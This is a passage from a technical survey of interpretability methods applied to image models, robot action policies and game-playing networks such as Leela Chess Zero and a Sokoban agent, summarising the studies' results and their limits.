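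It is also unclear how sparse a vision SAE should be. Joseph and colleagues still saw features that mixed several things when they limited CLIP to 64 or 128 active features, and they suggest allowing more. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) seems to favor greater sparsity. It found that SAE features in CLIP responded to one kind of thing much more consistently than CLIP's neurons did, judged by a benchmark built from a large user study, and that sparsity and a wide dictionary mattered most.

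Joseph and colleagues also found that an SAE's reconstruction lowered the model's loss when it replaced the activations in some layers of CLIP and of DINO, another image model. This is surprising because the reconstruction discards information, which would be expected to make the model worse. They suspect that the SAE removes noise, but have not established how.

### Are vision features interpretable?

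*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features from CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but images of lamps activated it most. Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned about countries from captions in a way that DINOv2 did not from images alone.

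That is plausible, but the comparison depends on which features each SAE happened to learn. DINOv2 could represent Brazil with a combination of features, or have a direction for it that its SAE did not learn. Striking, hand-picked examples are also weak evidence about the typical feature.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured how closely each feature in a sparse autoencoder matches a group of related ImageNet categories. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings that arranges the 1,000 categories in a tree, with several kinds of whale under "whale". For each feature, they found the smallest branch containing every category that activated it, then calculated what share of the categories in that branch activated the feature. A feature that responds to three of the four categories in its branch has a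 coverage of 0.75.

Of the 491,520 SAE features across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 (only about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the original dimensions. A feature that responds to a single category scores 1 automatically, but one late layer had 90 features that exactly matched a larger group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The SAEs clearly find some categories that individual dimensions do not. The measure is harsh, because a whale feature that also responded to one kind of sofa would have a coverage close to zero.

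Classifiers trained on DINOv2's SAE features instead of its original output were more accurate on a set of unusually difficult photographs (61.8%, up from 58.2%) but less accurate on paintings, cartoons and sculptures (66.3%, down from 75.2%). With a ResNet, SAE features did worse on every test set. The drop on artworks is larger than any of the gains, although Olson and colleagues present their features as better at generalising to new kinds of image.

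### Steering image models

Steering with an SAE means changing the strength of a feature. Simply replacing the activations with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the SAE's own errors. Stevens and colleagues therefore add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For a feature with strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, multiplying the strength by $\alpha$ then amounts to

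$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature, $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 2$ doubles it.

Stevens and colleagues changed the species that a classifier predicted by modifying features for a bird's markings. In a model that labels every part of a scene, they suppressed "sand" or "grass" without disturbing the other labels. These experiments show that the features affect the output.

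Olson and colleagues also used SAE features to steer Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. They edited its text encoder, the part that processes the description, so the result is useful for controlling images but is weaker evidence that SAEs work on networks that process images.

### Reconstructing the activations of a robot policy

Most recent work on agents concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that developers take a model already trained on images and text and train it to imitate the movements of expert demonstrations. Many of these policies therefore learn by imitation rather than from reward, and unlike the CoinRun agent, they do not estimate future reward. Results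 on them show how well SAEs work on networks that act, but provide little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a network's features.

Häon and colleagues decided against SAEs because SAEs need a lot of training data, their features depend on the dataset, and open robotics datasets are small. Later researchers overcame the shortage by recording activations while the policy performed its tasks, usually in a simulator.

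Robot control is also a demanding test of an SAE's reconstruction. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the policy continue its task. They did this for OpenVLA and for both parts of π0.5, a backbone that processes images and text and an action expert that produces the movements.

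| Part of the policy | Variance explained | Live features | Tasks completed with SAE | Without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 99.9–100% | 95.8–97.8% | 96.8% |
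| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 14.8–96.7% | 95.8–97.2% | 96.4% |

The SAE for layer 16 of OpenVLA explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot completed no tasks. OpenVLA encodes each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. A small error can select the wrong value, and these mistakes build up as the robot moves. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm almost still, so the camera image stopped changing and nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which seem to tolerate small errors much better.

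The same caution would apply to reusing a language model's dictionary after reinforcement learning has changed the model. A low reconstruction error would not show that the old dictionary still captures the information the model uses, so researchers would also have to check how the model behaves when the reconstruction replaces its original activations.

Few features stayed alive in OpenVLA's deeper layers, although Jin and colleagues used AuxK. Possible causes include a large activation mean and a lack of variety in the training data. Jin and colleagues trained each OpenVLA dictionary on only ten tasks and gave it 32,768 features, eight times the width of the layer. The π0.5 dictionaries were no wider than their layers, so the two models' shares of live features are not directly comparable.

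### One token at a time or an average?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy produces many activation vectors at each time step, for image patches, words and parts of the upcoming movement. Averaging these vectors before training the SAE saves computation but can discard information the robot needs. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained SAEs with and without averaging for five policies and measured how often the robot succeeded when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

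| Policy | Success with one vector per token | Success with averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

On π0.5, averaging merged the phases of approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, even though the SAE explained over 95% of the variance in the averaged vectors. X-VLA did better with averages, so there is no safe default for all five models. Averaging no longer caused a collapse on OpenVLA-OFT when Grant and colleagues used the SAE's reconstruction to correct the original activations instead of replacing them, but that is an easier test because much of the original information stays in place.

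### Finding features through events

Researchers can often name a feature in a language model from the passages that activate it or the words it makes more likely. A robot policy outputs small arm movements, each of which is hard to interpret without the many movements that follow. Jin and colleagues therefore look for features that change at recognisable events, such as grasping or releasing an object.

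The procedure first reduces the robot hand's path to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. Within each task, it then groups key points that have similar camera images, robot states and progress through the task. A group counts as an event if it occurs in at least half of the episodes. Finally, the procedure scores every live feature on how sharply its activation spikes, rises or falls around each event.

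The events depend on the hand's path and not on the SAE, so a match between a feature and an event is not built into the method. The procedure will probably miss an object slipping if the arm keeps moving as before.

Jin and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring features one at a time. In OpenVLA's last layer, this lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing the features that were most active overall lowered it only to about 64%, and removing random live features had almost no effect. The timing of a feature's activity therefore predicted its importance to the policy better than its strength did. But removing a feature chosen for one task hurt performance on other tasks about as much, so these features probably correspond to movements that many tasks share.

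The results on π0.5 were very different. Removing any single feature from the backbone changed success by less than 3 percentage points. In the action expert, removing one high-scoring feature usually reduced success from 96.4% to nearly zero, whether the researchers chose it for its timing or its overall activity. This shows that the action expert depends heavily on some features, but not that the event scores identify event-specific features.

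Grant and colleagues also found large differences between policies. Removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, perhaps because several features carry the same information. A feature may still be part of how the policy works even if removing it alone has no effect.

### Features that track failure and the future

Some features are active mainly when a robot is about to fail. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA and ranked them by how strongly each feature was active. The robot failed in 29 of the 30 attempts where feature 480 was most active, typically while almost motionless near its target. Feature 1578 was active while the robot carried an object towards a basket, and the robot succeeded in 28 of the 30 attempts where this feature was most active.

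The predictor of OpenVLA's failures did about as well with SAE features as with the original activations. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random failed attempt a higher risk than a random successful one, was 0.81 with the features and 0.80 without. The SAE preserved the information the predictor needed, but part of that information may be which task OpenVLA was attempting. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at putting away a book and only 12% at moving two moka pots, so recognising the moka pots would be a good way to predict failure.

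Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, asked whether features describe the present or anticipate the future. They compared ordinary VLA policies with world-action models, which also learn to predict what the robot will see. One of their measures takes the moments $A_j$ at which feature $j$ is active and compares its direction $d_j$ with the activations $y$ over the next $H$ steps:

$$\mathrm{FCS}_j = \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{t\in A_j}\ \max_{1\le\delta\le H}\cos(d_j,\,y_{t+\delta})$$

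A feature that only describes the present could still score well on predicting the future, because a scene often looks much the same a few steps later. Mai and colleagues partly address this by combining seven measures, including how well a feature predicts later actions. A classifier trained on human-labelled features then sorts each feature as memorised, reactive or predictive. The clearest predictive structure appeared in the only one of the seven policies that generates future images before it acts, but something else about that policy could also explain the difference.

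### Does steering change the robot's actions?

Editing a feature can change how a robot moves without making it fail. Jin and colleagues multiplied features in the π0.5 action expert by 1.5 while a simulated robot moved a bowl. One feature made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher and another 7.2 cm higher, and every attempt still succeeded. They chose these two from a larger group because the effect was clear. One of the two came from the random control features, which shows that the event scores are not needed to find such features.

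Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested steering more systematically in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They gave features names from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time on episodes not used to choose it. An SAE trained on a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights produced no valid names, so the names depend on what the policy learned.

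They then held single features at a high value while the robot was running. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features and directions had little effect.

In π0.5, steering also moved the arm along the axis in the feature's name, but in the opposite direction. Steering with a feature that was active when the arm was about to move in the positive direction along one axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with probes, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to the SAE. Someone who steered π0.5 by a feature's name would get the opposite of what they wanted, even though the name accurately describes when the feature is active.

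On a physical robot, Jin and colleagues found that suppressing selected features left the arm further from the coloured chips named in the instruction. The effect was clearest in the action expert's last layer. They kept the edits small because, in simulation, a slight change in the edit strength $\alpha$ could make task success collapse, and a similar collapse on a real arm could injure someone.

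Researchers can also find such controls without SAEs. Häon and colleagues used groups of neurons that OpenVLA's vocabulary links to words like "fast" and "slow". Activating the "fast" groups moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. This method needs no extra training data, but it only finds concepts that individual neurons represent.

### How many features belong to one scene?

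Robot recordings contain long runs of nearly identical frames, so an SAE can lower its loss by learning features for particular episodes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for movements and kinds of object, some of which could steer the robot, but many other features were specific to certain episodes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA.

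A policy's training data seems to affect which features it learns. Swann and colleagues report that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger datasets encouraged general features. Similarly, CoinRun agents trained on few levels had fewer interpretable features, although a memorised feature can also be easy to interpret.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute that memorisation is the normal state of these policies. They argue that the low share of general features came from averaging all the tokens in a frame and from naming features using the same episodes that activated them. With one vector per token and names tested on new episodes, they found features in OpenVLA that kept their meaning on a task the SAE was not trained on. The two results are compatible. Ahmed and colleagues show that general features exist and that averaging may hide them, but a dictionary could contain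 all of these features and still consist mostly of memorised ones.

A feature's label can fit new episodes and still miss that the feature depends on the scene. If the bowl was always in the same place during training, a feature for "reaching the bowl" and one for "reaching that place" will be active at the same moments. Grant and colleagues tried to separate the two with activation patching, copying the π0.5 action expert's activations from one task into another. In simulation, the robot followed the movements of the task the activations came from in 99.6% of cases. On a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the object's original position in all 50 trials.

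They conclude that the policy stores movements towards fixed coordinates, which would explain why such policies often fail when someone moves an object slightly. But the inserted activations came from two of the last layers before the output and replaced the policy's own at every step, so we would expect the old movement to come back. Without the insertion, the same robot went to the object's new position. Those late layers therefore seem to encode where to move, while earlier parts of the policy can still locate the object.

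## Can patching and circuit tracing be used on image models and game players?

Activation patching, circuit discovery, the logit lens and probes all work on image transformers or on networks that play chess and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Patching depends on an altered input, which was the hardest part to adapt because photographs and chessboards have no words to swap. The game studies give some of the most detailed accounts so far of how an agent chooses its moves. But in chess, researchers found many positions where the network computes the right move and then plays a different one.

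### How patching works

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The corrupted input could be "The capital of Italy is", which has the same length and grammar but a different answer. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the network on both sentences and save every activation.
2. Run it on the France sentence again, but overwrite one activation vector, such as the one at layer 10 for the word "France", with the vector saved from the Italy sentence.
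3. Let the later layers continue from there and record how far the score for "Paris" falls.
4. Repeat this for every layer and word.

A large drop means the overwritten vector held information that the network needed and that differs between the two sentences. One can also do the reverse and patch clean activations into the corrupted run to see which are enough to restore the answer.

Patching can't isolate the effect of anything the two sentences have in common, so the choice of corrupted input determines what it can find. This pair can show where the model stores the country, but not how it processes the word "capital". Studying that would require a pair such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

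### From components to circuits

Patching a component shows that it matters but not where its output goes. Circuit discovery therefore treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately), and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. In most transformers the residual stream is a plain sum, so one can change what node $u$ sends to node $v$ without changing what $u$ sends anywhere else. For a candidate circuit, the input to $v$ is

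$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of node $u$, $x$ is the clean input and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges in the circuit carry clean activations, and all the others carry corrupted ones.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in language models. Their procedure starts with every edge in the circuit and switches the edges to corrupted activations one at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the procedure removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. The resulting circuit is faithful if the network still does its task almost as well when only the remaining edges carry clean activations.

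The order in which the procedure tests edges can change the circuit it finds. Suppose edges A and B carry the same evidence and the network needs only one of them. If the procedure tests A first, removing it changes nothing, so the procedure discards A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Both circuits are faithful, but neither includes everything that the network uses.

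### Replacing the zebra

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted this procedure to vision transformers in *Seeing Through Circuits* and named the result Vi-CD. They used it to look for the circuit that recognises each category in a ViT-B classifier trained on ImageNet and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

A zebra in a photograph covers many patches, some of which also contain grass or sky, and no single patch means "zebra" in the way that one token means "France". Nor would a horse patch fit neatly into the same place. Blacking out the animal would produce an image unlike the training photographs, a familiar problem from attribution maps. Żukowska and colleagues instead used a dataset in which one model had outlined the object and a second, an inpainting model, had replaced it with plausible background. Each clean photograph of a zebra is therefore paired with an image of the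 same scene without the zebra. They used 128 photographs per category, all of which the network classified correctly.

Because the background is nearly the same in both pictures, patching edges that carry only background information makes no difference, and the procedure discards them. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. However, one cannot tell from the circuit whether the network also relies on the savannah to recognise a zebra, because the corrupted activations still contain the savannah and may be helping the circuit reach the right answer.

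A transformer's full graph has too many edges to test one by one, so Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer a single shared input instead of one per head. In a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, this reduces the number of edges from about 11,600 to about 2,000.

The second change was the number used to decide whether an edge matters. Conmy and colleagues used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after removing an edge. Vi-CD uses a difference in the target category's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). Żukowska and colleagues argue that comparing whole distributions suits vision less well because most vision classifiers have no fixed vocabulary of tokens. This reason is not very strong for ImageNet, which has a fixed list of 1,000 categories. A better one might be that KL divergence would also keep edges that affect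 only how the network ranks the other 999 categories, which doesn't affect whether it recognises the zebra.

The threshold also needed adjusting. It varied by category, from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP and from 0.016 to 0.072 for the ImageNet classifier.

### How good are the image circuits?

On the ImageNet classifier, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all the model's accuracy with fewer than 10% of its edges. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from language-model research. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate with integrated gradients. EAP did little better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG did better but needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD to reach the same accuracy.

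*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which introduced EAP, found that it did better than the slower procedure in language models. The paper mainly measured how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand, so its result does not contradict the one for images. But someone who chose a method for images based on the language results would probably have chosen the wrong one. Gradient estimates of patching were also unreliable in the robot policy π0.5. Vi-CD's accuracy requires more computation, because it has to test each edge with a real intervention. The largest model in the Vi-CD study was medium-sized.

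Repeated runs on different photographs of the same category gave different but overlapping circuits. Of the edges that appeared in at least one of two circuits, 60% to 80% appeared in both. Edges from attention heads varied most, and the overlap grew with the number of photographs. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to real redundancy in the network, as with edges A and B above. They suggest treating circuit discovery as sampling from many possible circuits. That seems right, and it means that an edge's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

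Related categories had similar circuits. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which most closely matched the circuit for another kind of gun.

The study also traced how CLIP models process a picture with a misleading word written on it. The models often give the word as their answer, so they may classify a photograph of a dog with "orange" written across it as an orange. The corrupted input is easy to make here, because the two versions of the photograph differ only in the added text. After finding the circuit, the researchers removed the direction associated with that text from the circuit's components.

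| Type of text | Attacks that succeed, before and after | Accuracy on normal photographs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose an edit strength that would stop about 90% of attacks, so the accuracy columns are the informative ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, except for text along the border. Editing the same number of random edges stopped far fewer attacks.

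A second test gave a less clear result. It measured how often the model wrongly matched harmless pictures to captions with weapon words inserted. Editing the circuits for three kinds of gun cut the error from 11.7% to about 5%, but editing random edges cut it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### Small changes to a chessboard

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Even without search, a similar network has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's move-proposing network without the search to find out whether it looks ahead internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

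The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activation vector at every layer. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Researchers can therefore apply methods designed for tokens to squares almost unchanged.

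The corrupted board took more work. Adding a queen next to the king would change the best move, but also nearly everything else that the network computes about the position. Jenner and colleagues wanted a small change whose importance only becomes clear to a player who looks ahead. They started with a few hundred candidates per position, each of which added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved one other piece. After discarding illegal positions, they kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

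- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
- A much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, hardly lowered its own estimate of that move.
- The change did not make the position much better for the player, which usually means that it created some other, obviously good move.

From the remaining boards, the researchers chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. This would normally rule out a board with an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece should land, because that pawn changes the weak network's output too. Using a weak network in this way filters out shallow effects, and it should also work in other domains where a weaker model exists.

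Leela normally takes the last eight positions as input, and inventing a believable history for every altered board would have been difficult. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone, and it played as well as before.

### Signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 chess puzzles that have one winning line and that Leela solves but the weak network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before the knight has moved.

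Patching one square at a time consistently showed that only the altered square mattered in early layers and that the landing square of the first move (g6) mattered most in late layers. In between, the most important square was often the landing square of the third move (h4). At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move ($\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 less relevant squares averaged 0.55.

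The researchers then looked for how this information travels through the network. One attention head, L12H12, often moves information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In 60% of the longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square changed the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

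The third piece of evidence was a probe. The usual recipe is to save activations from many inputs, label each input with the property of interest, train a simple classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Here the label was the landing square $t_3$ of the third move, and the probe copied the form of an attention head:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

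The vector $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, $t_1$ is the landing square of the first move, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The probe was right 92% of the time on Leela but only 15% of the time on a copy with random weights, so it could not have been computing the answer by itself.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They are less informative about how often it does so, because the puzzles were selected to be hard for a network that relies on simple rules. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because it captures a sacrificed piece. Where the two squares differed, most effects were weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of that head.

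In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this dependence on puzzle type further by sorting puzzles according to which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was important mainly after a sacrifice, especially when checkmate followed. A different head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate. Patching also showed effects from the fifth and seventh moves. By the seventh, the probe's accuracy was low but still higher than on a random network.

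The original study followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz added 609 positions with two moves that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it were comparing the two lines. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments can't easily distinguish them, because a network that had learned enough patterns about sequences of moves would also store and use those moves.

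### The right move, found and then dropped

The logit lens shows what a network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. In a language model, one takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the final normalisation, and multiplies by the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the output:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The lens works because most current language models normalise only the copy of the stream that each layer reads. The stream itself remains a plain sum, so skipping the later layers only leaves out their contributions. Leela normalises the stream itself after every addition, as the original 2017 transformer did. When the lens sends Leela's early activations straight to the output, they therefore miss the rescalings in the later layers.

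Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, solved this by asking what the lens does in an ordinary model. Skipping the later layers is the same as setting their outputs to zero. They did that in Leela too, but kept the later normalisations (without their bias terms):

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = P\big(\mathrm{LN}_n(\cdots \mathrm{LN}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)\cdots)\big)$$

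Here $\ell$ counts attention and MLP blocks separately, $n$ is the last block, and $P$ is the part of the network that turns activations into move scores. $P$ uses all 64 squares at once, whereas a language model predicts the next token from a single position. Patching did not need this kind of correction, but circuit discovery probably would, because it also assumes that the residual stream is a plain sum.

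To check that the lens gave sensible results, the researchers had the layers play chess against each other. The rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,117 after twelve layers, then to 2,268 at the output. Moves from the middle layers also tended to be of recognisable kinds, such as captures and checks.

The lens revealed a failure that patching had missed, in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first but Leela's final output is a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under the same selection rules. A correct answer in one of fifteen layers could be luck, so they repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was still unusually important, and the probe found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63% of the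 forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the last attention block, so only the final MLP block could have overturned it.

The winning move in these puzzles is usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. Leela tends to play a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that it had learned to prefer safety and tested this by steering. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in activation space that makes the network's moves reduce the opponent's threats more, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Steering at the second-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost.

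This shows that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. Steering may do more than undo the override, though, because it also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A network that favors riskier moves will do better on puzzles in general, since many are won by a sacrifice. In most of the games Leela was trained on, safer moves are presumably better.

The override does not seem to come from a flaw in the training objective. Leela learns to imitate the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average, so training would have rewarded that move if such positions had come up. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions, even if they had described the mechanism faithfully.

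### Probes and dictionaries in Sokoban

Leela is a transformer that learned to imitate search results. A network that plays Sokoban is a test case less similar to language models, because it is recurrent and learned from reward alone. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million parameters. The network has three convolutional layers with memory, which it applies three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the level.

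They trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do later, then edited the activations to change the probe's answer and watched whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. For a probe with direction $p$, the smallest edit that raises its output to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

For example, with $h = (1,0)$, $p = (1,2)$ and $\alpha = 6$, the probe's output starts at 1. The edit adds $(1,2)$, which gives $h' = (2,2)$ and an output of 6. If the output is already above $\alpha$, the edit leaves $h$ unchanged. A simpler edit, always adding $p$, had worked on easy handmade levels but had no measurable effect on hard ones.

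| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best-case measure counts an edit as successful if any alternative direction works without pushing a box into an obvious dead end. Three of the four probes predict the agent's behavior much better than they control it. The exception is the probe for boxes, which predicts over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. If the researchers had tested only prediction, all four probes would have looked like parts of the agent's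 plan.

Because the network acts over time, the researchers could also watch the plan develop. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward. The probe's accuracy improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments without them. When the researchers made the network process the first screen for six extra steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The circling seems to give the agent time to finish its plan, which analyzing single frames would not have revealed.

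Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the channels. The autoencoders found interpretable features, such as "the agent will move up next", but each already existed as a single channel. On features for the next action, the autoencoders' F1 scores were 5.9% lower on average than the channels' scores. Sparse autoencoders are useful when features overlap, as they seem to in language models. This network's memory updates each channel separately, which may lead it to store one feature per channel, and in that case an autoencoder can only add errors. For a small convolutional agent, it would be sensible to look at the individual channels before training anything on them.

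### Reading the plan from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and could label 75. Most of these are path channels, each tied to one or more directions. If a channel for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will move right at some point. Separate channels represent moves in the near and distant future, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

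To test the labels, they erased the information each channel carried over from earlier steps but let the channel recompute its value from the current screen. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

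Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The criticism of probes is convincing only for the agent's own path.

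Because the plan was visible in single channels, the researchers could read part of the algorithm from the weights. Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and its target is at the right end. The network first activates the "right" channel at the box and next to the target. Small filters, called plan extension kernels, then copy this activation one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two halves meet. Other filters let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight. Walls and other obstacles add negative values. If a path runs into one, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the path and leaving room for another route. When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

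Two experiments support this account. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two equally good routes both active. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 helped the agent keep longer paths intact, and it then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 levels. The researchers also found the kernels in four other networks they had trained from different random starting points.

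No one has described a language model of any size in this much detail from its weights. But the method relied on a person looking at 96 channels, on features that match channels, and on a game in which both the plan and the activations are grids. It would be hard to repeat on a network without these advantages.

### A method that went from mazes to text

Most of these methods moved from language models to other networks, but steering vectors also went the other way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a convolutional agent trained to find cheese in a maze. They subtracted its activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference from the agent's activations made it largely ignore the cheese. Several of the same researchers then tried the idea on GPT-2, calling it activation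 addition. They took the difference between its activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the activations for other text.

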